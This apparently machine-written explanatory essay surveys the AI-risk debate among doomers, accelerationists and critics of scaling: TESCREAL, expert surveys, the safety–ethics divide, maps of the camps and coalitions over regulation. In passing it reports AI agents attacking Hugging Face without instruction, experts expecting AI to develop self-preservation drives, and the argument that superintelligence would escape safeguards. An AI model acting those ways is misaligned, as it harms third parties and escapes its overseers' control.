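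It is also unclear whether the warnings bring in money. Anthropic's value shows that investors tolerate them, but it doesn't show that the warnings raise that value, since a company with popular software and fast-growing sales could be worth as much without mentioning extinction. Swoboda and colleagues consider the strategy risky, because frightened voters and politicians usually want more regulation. The day after Stoller first published his essay, Altman said that selling OpenAI's shares to the public at that point would be "ill-advised". This doesn't fit well with the idea that he was trying to profit from public fear, although he may have had other reasons to wait.

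The question of trust has a clearer answer. The odds of something are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, and a warning should change them like this:

odds after = odds before × P(warning if the danger is real) / P(warning if it is not)

Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 percent chance that AI is as dangerous as the warnings claim. A chief executive who benefits from alarm might be 80 percent likely to issue a warning if the danger is real and 60 percent likely if it isn't. Hearing that warning should raise the estimate only from 10 percent to about 13 percent. A retired scientist with nothing to sell might be 50 percent likely to warn if the danger is real and 10 percent likely if it isn't, so the scientist's warning should raise the same 10 percent estimate to about 36 percent.

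A self-interested warning is therefore weaker evidence of danger, but it is not evidence of safety. Warnings also come from people outside the industry. Academics, politicians and charity workers signed the 2023 statement on extinction alongside executives. Geoffrey Hinton left Google before he began speaking freely. Yudkowsky and Soares have a best-selling book to promote, but the policy they propose in it would shut the industry down.

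The strongest form of the charge doesn't assume that anyone is lying. Seymour argues that the risk serves inside the companies as a justification for building the technology, on the grounds that careless people will build it if careful people don't. That belief is very convenient for people who stand to get rich by building it first. This is a good reason not to let the companies write the rules, whether or not the danger is real, and most doomers outside the industry could accept it.

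Seymour also argues that the idea of the danger is confused. He says that a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat, and that nothing "went rogue" when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI had loosened the models' restrictions and given them software built for hacking exercises, so they did what it had set them up to do. He has a point about the hacking, but nobody had told the agents to attack another company. The harm to Hugging Face would also be much the same whether they had a real goal or just behaved exactly as if they had one.

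Warnings from insiders could also cause harm in a less discussed way, by making AI sound more capable than it is. Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026) argues that exaggerating AI's abilities has encouraged people to use it in war and health care before it is ready, and to accept its answers when they are wrong. A doctor who keeps hearing that AI may soon outthink everyone might well check its advice less carefully. The argument seems plausible, although the companies' marketing could have the same effect.

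Not all left-wing critics of the industry want people to ignore the warnings. Eight days before it ran Seymour's essay, Jacobin published *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), which treats existential risk as real and as a reason to confront the industry's power. In *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, in The Nation, Futrelle (2026) tells readers to be afraid and calls for aggressive regulation. In the title of one article, Current Affairs takes the executives at their word and draws a conclusion they would rather avoid: *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn't Exist*.

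### TESCREAL and the charge of shared ideology

Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres think doomers and the builders of AGI belong to the same tradition. In 2023 they coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements, according to DAIR's *TESCREAL*.

| Letter | Movement | Main idea |
|---|---|---|
| T | Transhumanism | People should use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing |
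| E | Extropianism | An optimistic branch of transhumanism that began in the late 1980s and hopes for endless growth |
| S | Singularitarianism | Superhuman machines will soon transform the world, and people should help bring this about |
| C | Cosmism (its modern form) | People will merge with machines and spread through space |
| R | Rationalism | An online community, centred on LessWrong, that tries to reason better and worries a lot about AI |
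| EA | Effective altruism | People should use evidence to do the most good |
| L | Longtermism | Improving the distant future is one of the most important moral tasks |

In their 2024 paper, Gebru and Torres argue that the ideals behind the pursuit of AGI go back to the British and American eugenics movement, which wanted to improve humanity by controlling who had children. They say the builders of AGI have kept many of the eugenicists' prejudices and use words like "safety" to avoid accountability. They want researchers to work instead on systems that have well-defined tasks and can be tested for safety.

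There is good evidence of shared roots. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, was a prominent eugenicist. Konstantinou writes in *Move Fast and Kill All Humans* that the young Yudkowsky imagined machines replacing people or merging with them and filling "the stars with fun and wonder". OpenAI was founded partly out of fear of what Google might do with AI. Torres, who belonged to these circles from 2009 to 2019, goes further in *The Media Is Failing Us* (2026), saying that every major company racing to build superintelligence grew directly out of the movement and that its founders originally wanted utopia more than profit.

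In *Empire of AI*, Karen Hao similarly treats "boomers" and "doomers" as two factions that share a belief. Both think AGI is coming and will change everything, but they disagree about whether it will save humanity or destroy it. This explains how people who feared AI came to found the companies building it, which the story of two opposing camps leaves out.

But the thesis is too broad. Google and Meta made fortunes from advertising long before they joined the race. Hinton and Bengio came to their fears after decades of academic work on neural networks, not through Extropian mailing lists. Even Globaia, which presents the paper's ideas for a general audience, warns that not everyone linked to the seven movements holds all the views, and that many people working on AI don't know how close they are to these movements. Expecting powerful AI also takes much less ideology than it did in 2009. Someone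 who has never heard of cosmism could expect it after reading that an AI had helped prove the Riemann hypothesis.

The more basic objection is that an idea's origin doesn't determine whether it is true. Ronald Fisher, whose theorem the founders of e/acc used in their argument for free markets, was a committed eugenicist. He also developed much of modern statistics, and researchers who measure racial bias in software still use his methods, rightly, because they work. An argument that superintelligence would be hard to control should likewise be judged on its premises.

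The history still matters, first because agreement is weaker evidence when people have learned from each other. Karpf observes that almost everyone in AI safety also belongs to the rationalist community. If ten people got their fears from the same few books and blogs, their agreement should count for much less than if each had reached the same view separately.

The other concerns what the warnings are meant to protect. When Nick Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in 2002, he included extinction and anything else that permanently ruined humanity's potential. Torres takes this to mean any event that prevents a "cosmic posthuman utopia". On that view, a future in which digital beings replaced humanity might count as a success. Torres concludes that our species will probably die out even if the companies align superintelligence with their own values. This is a serious challenge to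 someone like Dario Amodei, who has written about uploading minds to computers. It is a much weaker objection to a campaign to stop building superintelligence, because a ban would protect ordinary people whatever its supporters hope for in the distant future.

### Complaints from the safety side

Häggström, whose sympathies lie mainly with AI safety, found that calls for the other side to step back came overwhelmingly from the AI ethics side, though he had expected each side to accuse the other of stealing attention. The safety researchers he talked to almost never objected to work on bias or privacy, but they resented being told to stop talking about extinction.

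Häggström also complains that critics rarely explain where the argument for catastrophe goes wrong. Meredith Whittaker has called existential risk "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story", which is memorable but doesn't identify a false premise. He objects to calling these risks "long-term", since many people at the leading companies expected superhuman AI within ten years.

The complaint about missing arguments is partly fair. The distraction, sales-pitch and TESCREAL charges are about the people who give the warnings or the effects of giving them, and many critics who make these charges don't address whether the warnings are true. But Seymour attempts to, with his argument about goals.

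The imbalance in who complains proves less than Häggström suggests. Someone whose subject already interests ministers and billionaires has little reason to ask others to be quiet. Having decided that the ethicists' arguments are weak, he also looks for psychological reasons why they dismiss extinction risk. He labels this speculation, but it has the same flaw as the TESCREAL thesis, because explaining why people hold a belief doesn't show that it is false.

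Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* makes the more political complaint that the left has largely refused to engage with what AI may soon be able to do. It quotes Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who called this "a generational mistake". The left-wing articles of September 2026 suggest this was starting to change.

### How far apart the two fields are

In 2022 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who was new to AI safety, joked that AI safety and AI ethics "despise each other" like the rival rebel groups in a Monty Python film. Two studies of the fields' papers suggest that most researchers in each field ignore the other.

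Roytburg and Miller studied 6,442 papers and found that about 83 percent of collaborations stayed within either AI safety or AI ethics. The separation is real, since the figure would be about 50 percent if researchers who work in only one field had picked partners from either at random. But the 83 percent seems to leave out everyone who works in both fields, and 51 percent of the researchers with at least two papers had used terms from both. The figure matches a calculation that counts only specialists. Among collaborations that involve a safety specialist, 73.5 percent are with another safety specialist, and the equivalent figure for ethics is 68.2 percent. For every 100 collaborations between the two groups, there are therefore about 277 within safety and 214 within ethics, so 491 of 591, or 83.1 percent, stay within one field.

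They also report that 5 percent of papers account for more than 85 percent of the links between the fields. Most of this concentration comes from a few people writing with many others, as happens in many sciences, so it is weak evidence of a gap between these two fields. Their detailed results are for authors, and show that the best-connected 5 percent lie on 88.1 percent of the shortest chains of co-authors from one field to the other. When they shuffled the "safety" and "ethics" labels at random, the figure was still 86.4 percent. Better evidence of a gap is that chains of up to five collaborations connect 16.9 percent of safety and ethics pairs, compared with 21.5 percent when the labels are random.

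In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) examined how AI ethics and AI safety papers discuss each other's field. They collected 1,775 papers from the two main ethics conferences and 1,780 safety papers, many of them from laboratories' websites. An AI model scored each paper on how seriously it discussed the other field and how far it combined ideas from both.

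They classed 95.4 percent of the papers as disengaged. A paper on bias in hospital software has no particular reason to discuss an AI takeover, so this figure is less bad than it sounds. Of the remaining 163 papers, 72 put the two sets of concerns side by side without really connecting them, 59 tried to find common ground, and 32 rejected the other field's approach outright. Those 32 comprised 26 ethics papers and 6 safety papers, which fits Häggström's impression of which side does the complaining. But 26 papers is about 1.5 percent of the ethics collection, so open hostility is rare in academic work, even if it is common on social media.

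The scores are approximate. The model's scores agreed only moderately with the researchers' at first, and agreement improved after the researchers read the model's explanations and changed some of their own scores.

The study also found that the fields often work on the same problems from different directions.

| Shared problem | Typical question in AI ethics | Typical question in AI safety |
|---|---|---|
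| Explaining decisions | Can someone who was refused a loan find out why and challenge it? | Can engineers see inside a model well enough to control it? |
| Testing | Does the system treat groups of people fairly? | Does it have dangerous abilities? |
| New conditions | Does it stay fair when the population changes? | Does it stay reliable in unfamiliar situations? |
| Human values | Whose values should it follow? | How can it learn values from people's feedback? |

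The fields meet most directly on questions of values. Some of the 59 papers use a method from safety, such as training a model on people's preferences, to study an ethical question, such as whose preferences should count when people disagree. None of the 59 deals with making systems resistant to attack, although about a fifth of the disengaged papers do.

When AI safety and AI ethics researchers work separately, one field's solution may get in the way of the other's. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite evidence that methods for making language models less toxic can bias them against marginalised groups. A similar conflict arises when a company decides whether to let the public download a model. A safety researcher may want to keep it private so that criminals can't remove its safeguards, while an ethics researcher may object that this leaves a few companies in control of who can use it.

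## Where the critics sit: a line, a triangle or several scales

Critics of scaling want AI companies to slow down, as doomers do, but most of them doubt that AI will kill everyone, as accelerationists do. They can therefore seem to sit halfway between the other two camps. Several researchers have measured how opinions about AI divide, but most asked about catastrophe, and on that subject a critic of scaling can easily look like an accelerationist.

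### AI as a tool and AI as an agent

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts. About two-thirds were academics, 16 percent worked in industry and 9 percent worked on AI safety. The experts rated their agreement with nine statements on a five-point scale and chose when people should build AGI, with options from "never" to "as fast as possible". The survey defined AGI as AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

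The answers formed two clusters. Some experts saw AI as a "controllable tool". They tended to believe that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn off an AI that misbehaves, and that talk of catastrophe is generally overstated. Others saw AI as an "uncontrollable agent". They expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves, and thought technical researchers should worry about catastrophic risks.

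People with the tool view preferred faster development. Experts who wanted AGI soon gave an average rating of 3.4 to the statement that people can always turn a bad AI off, compared with 1.8 among those who never wanted AGI.

These clusters are tendencies, and many people don't fit neatly into either. 77 percent agreed that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 percent agreed that such risks are overstated. These figures add up to 120 percent, so at least 20 percent agreed with both statements. The two views are compatible, because a danger can be exaggerated and still deserve some attention.

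Field suspects that much of the scepticism comes from unfamiliarity. Only 21 percent of the experts knew a fair amount about instrumental convergence, a central part of the doomers' argument. Those who knew more about it were less likely to call the risks overstated. But the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in that belief. Scepticism could also cause the unfamiliarity, since someone who finds the idea silly has little reason to read about it.

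The sample was small and far from random. Field emailed 1,090 people and about 10 percent replied. Only about ten were safety researchers, and most came from one fellowship programme in Cambridge.

The choice of questions matters more than the sample for locating critics of scaling. Field took the nine statements from common objections to AI safety, so none is about wages, pollution or corporate power. A critic who saw AI as a tool and thought extinction far-fetched would fall in the same cluster as people who want AGI as soon as possible, and would differ from them only on the question about speed.

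Some respondents used the optional written answers to raise concerns the ratings didn't cover. One said the pressing danger was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways". Another described slow damage to society from fake news, inequality and autonomous weapons.

Larger surveys can miss the critics too. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Margaret Mitchell, the former co-leader of Google's AI ethics team, complains that a big survey of AI researchers did not recruit from FAccT and AIES, the main conferences on AI ethics. The organisers had invited Mitchell, but she didn't take part because she generally ignores emails from strangers asking her to do more work. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam describes a University College London survey of more than 4,000 researchers and concludes that most are not especially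 worried about extinction, which sets them apart from typical doomers but doesn't make them accelerationists.

It is better to ask about both kinds of harm. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, had 272 experts rate 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. After each round the experts could read one another's reasons and change their ratings. They thought that five risks had more than a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, even if people took practical precautions:

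- dangerous AI capabilities
- weapons and cyberattacks
- concentration of power
- inequality and unemployment
- environmental harm

Doomers talk mostly about the first two and critics of scaling mostly about the others. But a catastrophe in this study could be a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion, which is far short of extinction. The averages also can't show whether the same experts worried about everything on the list, since half the panel might have worried about weapons and the other half about inequality.

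Averages hide similar differences among the public. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026) sorted Americans into four groups by their answers to questions about AI risk. The "Extreme Alarm" group had the greatest concern and distrust, yet its opinion of AI driving was middling. The "Moderate Skeptics" worried less about AI in general but were very doubtful about letting it drive.

### What people disagree about when they disagree about extinction

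In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) studied 491 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, a series of long interviews popular in the technology industry. They used language models to break each guest's reasoning about AI into separate premises, which could be claims about present facts, forecasts, claims about cause and effect, value judgements or definitions.

The researchers then paired every optimistic conclusion about existential risk with every pessimistic one from a different speaker, even if the two had never met. Of the 9,182 pairs, 7,526 contradicted each other. The models looked in each pair for root disagreements, which are those that don't depend on another disagreement. They found at least one clash of premises in 7,477 pairs, and the percentages for existential risk are based on those pairs. The researchers did the same for jobs and for human relationships.

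| Type of root disagreement | Existential risk | Jobs | Relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 40.1% | 37.8% | 42.3% |
| Forecasts | 25.7% | 47.8% | 10.7% |
| Present facts | 19.0% | 7.5% | 6.9% |
| Values | 11.1% | 6.7% | about 30% |
| Definitions | about 4% | under 1% | about 10% |

Forecasts made up only 10.7 percent of the premises in the arguments about existential risk but a far larger share of the root disagreements. Claims about present facts were 38.6 percent of the premises but only 19 percent of the root disagreements.

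Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about how AI will behave. LeCun expects it to improve gradually, with engineers adding safeguards along the way, and thinks people could use good AIs to stop bad ones. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, thinks nobody can keep a superintelligence under control for ever. He replies that a system that keeps changing itself will eventually escape any safeguard, and that humanity would get no second chance. Evidence could in principle settle much of their dispute.

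In the debate over relationships with AI, Eugenia Kuyda, who builds AI companions, argues that they reduce loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman doesn't dispute her measurements, but he thinks contact with a real person is worth more, and no experiment will settle whether he is right.

The study has some limits. Fridman chooses his guests, and many of them are technologists. The 7,526 pairs come from only 193 conclusions, so a single pessimistic conclusion can appear in dozens of pairs, though Koçak and colleagues allow for this in their margins of error. Two doctoral students accepted 196 of 200 extracted arguments without reservation, but they did not check how the models classified the disagreements.

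The study also had to label each conclusion optimistic, neutral or pessimistic about a particular risk. On existential risk, the optimists include four speakers who said the real danger is that AI will make bias, fraud and inequality worse. The label is correct for the question about extinction, but it puts people alarmed about AI's effects on society on the same side as Marc Andreessen, who has also appeared on the podcast.

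The researchers' figures show why one label is not enough. They assigned 1,047 of the conclusions to more than one topic, and 174 of those, about one in six, had different labels on different topics. The robotics researcher Sergey Levine, for instance, said that today's systems are risky because they aren't reliable enough and people misuse them, not because they are too capable. The researchers count this as optimism about extinction and pessimism about reliability.

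### Maps with two ends

The simplest map is a line from doomers to accelerationists. eNCA's *Doomers and boosters* (2026), a September guide by the news agency AFP, adds a "cautious middle". Its doomers include Hinton, Bengio, Yudkowsky and Dario Amodei, and its accelerationists include Andreessen, David Sacks, Jensen Huang and LeCun. Its middle consists of OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which talk about safety while trying to keep regulation light.

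The guide leaves out critics of scaling. It mentions in passing that people across America oppose data centres, but doesn't place them in a camp. It also puts OpenAI and Google in the middle, which fits their tone more than their conduct, since they are building advanced AI about as fast as anyone in the world.

Academics often draw a different line, from AI ethics to AI alignment. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, call this a false binary. They treat the usual picture of each side as a stereotype, list what the two sides have in common, and argue that there are more than two camps. Accelerationists don't fit naturally on this line, just as critics of scaling don't fit naturally on AFP's.

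### Maps with three or more groups

In their 2023 *New York Times* essay, Schneier and Nathan Sanders sorted people by the words they use. "Doomsayers" talk about safety and the far future, "reformers" about ethics and present injustice, and "warriors" about national security and competition. Timnit Gebru is one of the reformers, the group Schneier and Sanders mostly support.

The warriors include both people who sincerely fear China and people who want to make money. Sam Altman counts as a warrior because he asked for rules against criminals and terrorists that would also burden his smaller rivals, even though he had signed the statement on extinction four months earlier. The investor Reid Hoffman counts as one too, although he wanted to speed AI up, so accelerationists have no group of their own.

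*The “public debate” about AI is confusing for the general public*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, describes the three groups closest to the camps in this debate: doomers, boosters and "realists", who worry most about powerful people using AI to harm others. It mainly argues that any two of these groups unite against the third on some issue.

| Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Is existential risk a major worry now? | Doomers | Boosters and realists |
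| Is too little regulation worse than too much? | Doomers and realists | Boosters |
| Is something like AGI likely within five years? | Doomers and boosters | Realists |

The post uses this to explain a public debate in Toronto that year, in which Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued that AI research poses an existential threat. Their opponents, LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, were on the same side only because of the question, and their arguments were hard to reconcile. LeCun thought engineers would solve the problems and AI would do enormous good. Mitchell doubted that AI would be powerful enough to threaten humanity any time soon, and worried about jobs and disinformation.

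Meyer (2023), in *The A.I. safety debate isn't just polarized—it's worse than that*, also counted at least three extremes. He noted that Andreessen and Meredith Whittaker, one of the critics of scaling, both dismissed extinction warnings as unscientific. But Andreessen wanted everyone to build AI as fast as possible, while Whittaker, when asked, wouldn't name one good use for it under the current companies.

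The realist group has its own problem, because "AI and power" can mean very different things. It includes Gebru, who fears large technology companies, and two commentators who mainly fear what China will do with AI. Someone who wants to beat China might welcome the data centres that Gebru opposes.

Justen sorts people by their social ties as well as their beliefs. To count as a "tribe", a group needs some camaraderie and shared institutions, such as conferences, funders or online forums. His tribes include AI safety, e/acc, and the ethics and bias camp, which has grown into a broader left-leaning opposition that he calls "Bluesky AI", after the social network. This opposition now also objects to AI's use of water, energy and copyrighted work.

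Justen finds two more tribes in Donald Trump's coalition. The "Tech Right" has absorbed much of e/acc, while the "MAGA base" distrusts technology companies and worries about jobs, children and religious values. The MAGA base is hard to place on maps made in 2023 because it shares many of the critics' complaints but little of their politics. A drawback of Justen's approach is that it omits opinions that have no community behind them. He leaves out the view of AI as normal technology because nobody holds conferences or lobbies for it, although many people may agree with it.

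Axios' *The three realities of AI*, from April 2026, divides people by their experience with the technology. Power users run AI agents all day, doubters still think of AI as an unreliable chatbot, and resisters understand what it can do and want no part of it. This division would split the critics of scaling, because some are doubters and others are resisters. It would also group resisters who oppose a data centre with those who fear extinction.

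*AI discourse analyzed*, which grouped essays and social media posts by content, found a cluster it names "Paradigm Skeptics". They think that current methods won't lead to AGI and that people should concentrate on present harm. Their position is close to that of the critics of scaling, but the critics' argument doesn't depend on the prediction about AGI.

| What the map measures | Groups | Where critics of scaling go |
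|---|---|---|
| Fear of AI against enthusiasm | Doomers, accelerationists, cautious companies | Nowhere |
| The language people use | Doomsayers, reformers, warriors | Reformers |
| People's biggest worry | Doomers, boosters, realists | Realists, with some China hawks |
| Beliefs and social ties | AI safety, ethics and bias, e/acc, Tech Right, MAGA base | Ethics and bias |
| Experience of using AI | Power users, doubters, resisters | Split between doubters and resisters |

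### A test of the single line

Every possible pair of camps sometimes unites against the third. This matters because a single pair doing so would prove little, since at least two of three groups must give the same answer to any yes-or-no question.

Doomers, accelerationists and critics of scaling don't fit on a line if each question divides it at one point, with everyone to the left answering yes and everyone to the right answering no. On such a line, the camps at the two ends could never agree with each other against the camp in the middle. But doomers and accelerationists do agree against the critics on whether AI will soon be able to do most intellectual work, so the critics can't be in the middle. Putting a different camp there doesn't help, because every camp is sometimes the odd one out.

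An exception is that both ends of a line may reject a compromise, for opposite reasons. In a comment under the LessWrong post, its author guesses that realists would welcome the European Union's AI law as a decent start, boosters would say it stifles innovation, and doomers would say it misses the main danger. If doomers and boosters agreed only on that, the critics could still be in the middle. But they also agree on a forecast about AGI, which is not a compromise, so that agreement is evidence against the single line.

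### Five scales

One of the first replies to the LessWrong post suggested using separate scales, because people's views don't cluster neatly. The table uses five, each from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high). The ratings are rough judgements based on public statements, and some people in each camp would deserve different ones.

| | Expected AI power | Extinction risk | Weight given to present harm | Trust in companies | Desired speed |
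|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doomers | 5 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Accelerationists | 5 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Critics of scaling | 2 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Amodei | 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Bengio | 5 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Gary Marcus | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| *Position of the critics* | *Outside* | *Level with accelerationists* | *Outside* | *Outside* | *Between* |

Critics of scaling fall between doomers and accelerationists only on speed. They expect less of the technology than either camp, care more about present harm and trust companies less. They are at the same end of the scale as accelerationists on extinction.

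Doomers get a 3 for present harm because, as Justen notes, AI safety has broadened since 2023 to include job losses, child safety and the concentration of power. They get a 2 for trust, but they are deeply split on it. People close to Yudkowsky tend to see Anthropic as a hypocrite, while others in AI safety hope it will be the careful company that prevents disaster. *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* describes a similar division between those who would let companies regulate themselves and those who want binding standards like those for medicines.

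The critics' rating of 2 for expected power is the least secure, because their argument doesn't require it. Someone could read about the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, conclude that AI will soon be extremely powerful, and oppose scaling more strongly than before.

Adding up the differences across the five scales gives a rough distance between camps. Doomers and accelerationists are 12 points apart. If the critics stood between them on every scale, going from doomers to accelerationists by way of the critics would also take 12 points. In fact it takes

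11 + 13 = 24

The three distances are 11, 12 and 13, so the camps are roughly equally far apart and a triangle represents them much better than a line. Changing any one rating by a point would change the 12-point detour by at most 2 points. Even if the critics' expected power rose from 2 to 5, the detour would still be 6 points.

The triangle works less well for individuals. Bengio's ratings always fall within the range from doomers to critics, and a commenter on the LessWrong post describes him as fairly concerned about both extinction and power. Marcus is also between those two camps, but nearer the critics.

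Amodei is the one who falls between the doomers and the accelerationists. He is within their range on every scale, though much closer to the doomers. AFP therefore had some reason to look for the middle among the companies, even though it grouped Amodei with the doomers.

Five scales still leave out some disagreements. The same commenter thinks Altman and Yudkowsky agree that AI could be extremely dangerous and disagree mainly about how hard the danger is to prevent. Two people could give the same rating for extinction risk before any precautions and still act differently. One might join a laboratory because they think the problem is hard but solvable, while the other might campaign to close that laboratory because they think the problem is hopeless at the present pace.

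### Are the critics the middle?

The best case for placing critics of scaling in the middle is that they expect an outcome between extinction and paradise. Doomers fear that AI will destroy humanity, and accelerationists expect it to bring an age of abundance. A typical critic expects the world to carry on, but with dirtier air near data centres, worse jobs for some people and much richer technology companies.

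Many critics also ask for something in between, with less AI than accelerationists want to build and more than Yudkowsky would allow. *Stochastic Parrots* asked researchers to weigh the costs first and document their data, which is far milder than a worldwide halt. Reformers among the critics would keep a lot of AI, as long as it was small and useful.

But critics can also look moderate when their answers are averaged. Suppose a survey measured support for AI as the average of two scores out of 5, one for how safe people think humanity is from AI and one for how fast they want it built. With the ratings above, doomers would average 1 and accelerationists 5. Critics would score 5 for safety from extinction and 2 for speed, for an average of 3.5. Someone with mild views, who scored 3 and 4, would also average 3.5. Both would look moderate, even if the critic was campaigning to shut down the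 local data centre.

Attitudes to today's products also count against the idea that critics are in the middle, because on that scale the doomers come between the other two camps. Justen observes that Bluesky AI tends to despise AI products even more than people who think AI may end the world do. He says the typical AI safety advocate generally likes technology and "loves a good Waymo ride" (a trip in a driverless taxi).

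Doomers want researchers to learn how to control powerful AI, but success could also divide them from critics of scaling. Another commenter under the LessWrong post points out that such control might help the people realists worry about, since an AI that reliably obeys its owner makes a bad owner more dangerous. To a doomer, a company with a perfectly obedient superintelligence has solved the hardest problem, but a critic of scaling could see the same company as the worst outcome short of extinction.

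Andreessen's manifesto treats doomers and critics as a single enemy, despite their differences. Grouping them is fair if all that matters is whether somebody wants to slow AI down.

A group in the middle should also get something it wants when the groups on either side of it compromise. If doomers and accelerationists agreed to let companies build as many data centres as they liked, provided that every new model passed strict tests for dangerous abilities, both camps would get something they wanted. The critics would not, because people in Memphis would still breathe exhaust from the turbines that power data centres, data labellers would be paid no more, and the same few companies would own the results.

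## What each camp asks for and when they join forces

People who disagree about what AI will do can still support the same law. The table shows each camp's usual position on five demands. "Frontier" models are the most advanced at a given time.

| Demand | Doomers | Accelerationists | Critics of scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt or slow the training of frontier models | Yes, but they disagree about how far to go | Only if a company chooses to | Want companies to stop treating scale as the main goal |
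| Federal law that overrides state AI laws | Mostly oppose it | Want it, with few rules | Oppose it |
| Limits on data centres | Some want them, to restrict computing power | Oppose them | Want them, mostly for local reasons |
| Protection for workers and copyright | Rarely a priority | Prefer markets and existing law | Want it |
| Audits of AI companies | Compulsory, for dangerous abilities | Voluntary | Compulsory, by people the companies don't pay |

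Doomers and critics of scaling are fairly close on most of these demands, but their first big opportunity to work together ended in a quarrel.

### The 2023 pause letter

The open letter of March 2023 asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. A critic of scaling could have agreed with parts of it. The letter, which appears in Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023), asks whether people should "automate away all the jobs", objects to leaving such decisions to "unelected tech leaders", and cites *Stochastic Parrots* in support.

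Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) rejected the letter, which had cited their research. In their reply of 31 March, *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, they argued that the harm from AI is already here and results from what people and companies do with automated systems. They wanted regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as marking synthetic images so that people can recognise them, but said that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these, as quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*.

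Margaret Mitchell objected in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. She was right, since OpenAI had not published the model's size or the computing power it used. She also thought the letter's priorities suited the supporters of the Future of Life Institute, which published it. The Musk Foundation was a major donor to the institute, and Elon Musk signed the letter and announced his own AI company that July.

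Still, a pause would have stopped the growth in model size that *Stochastic Parrots* had warned about. Its authors rejected the proposal because of the reasons given for it, even though the policy was close to what they wanted. This makes sense if the reasons for a pause determine what happens next. Regulators who believed the problem was a future digital mind might have spent the six months on that problem and then let scaling resume, without improving conditions for data workers.

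No leading laboratory paused. Dario Amodei still thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because nobody could have used the extra time well. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he compares studying alignment on the models of that period to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. The critics could have used the time, though, because writing a labour law doesn't require a dangerous model.

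### The vote on state laws

In 2025 accelerationists came close to winning one of their main demands when the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Supporters argued that companies could not follow fifty sets of rules and still stay ahead of China. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill.

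Steve Bannon, the populist broadcaster and former adviser to Donald Trump, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator who has spent much of her career fighting large companies, both opposed the ban. Bannon saw it as a gift to technology billionaires at the expense of workers. Warren wanted states to keep their power to protect consumers. Marsha Blackburn, the Republican senator from Tennessee who led the effort to remove the ban, worried about children online and about musicians whose voices AI can copy. Amodei opposed the ban because Congress was offering no federal rules to replace the state ones.

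The senators agreed less than the 99 votes suggest. By then the ban's supporters knew they had lost, and even Ted Cruz, who had led the campaign for it, voted to remove it. But the alliance behind the vote was real, and it was easy to hold together because nobody had to give anything up. Without the ban, California could regulate catastrophic risk and Tennessee could protect singers.

The alliance won again in December 2025, when Republican leaders dropped an attempt to put a similar ban in the annual defence bill. Trump then signed an executive order, which didn't need a vote in Congress, telling government lawyers to challenge state AI laws in court.

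A better offer might split the opponents of a ban. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who fears extinction, says that federal law should not override state rules on frontier models, but that it could override those on deepfakes, content labelling and child safety. Rules on these subjects are among those that Blackburn and many critics of scaling care about most. Doomers could therefore trade away state laws that their allies want in return for strong federal rules on catastrophe.

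Some of the ban's supporters have since had reason to regret the lack of federal rules. *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) describes AI executives who had backed Trump's deregulation but by June 2026 were complaining that his ad hoc crackdown on their industry was worse than anything Joe Biden had proposed.

### The statement on superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute tried again in October 2025 with a much shorter text. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Bannon, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, and Prince Harry and his wife, Meghan, but no head of a leading AI company.

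The statement listed several reasons for concern, from lost jobs and civil liberties to extinction, so people could sign it for any of them. The demand for public support also addressed one of the critics' complaints, that a few executives are making decisions for everyone.

The statement offered critics of scaling little else. Companies could have obeyed the ban while building ever larger models, provided they stopped short of superintelligence. The statement also did not mention electricity or data workers' pay. Someone who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy would expect a ban on it to have no effect on the industry. The ban also had a version of the problem Mitchell found in 2023, because people would have to agree on when a system was about to become superintelligent.

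The signatories had agreed on a single sentence rather than a programme, and the ban made no progress in the United States. In September 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "AI" with "Super Intelligence", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

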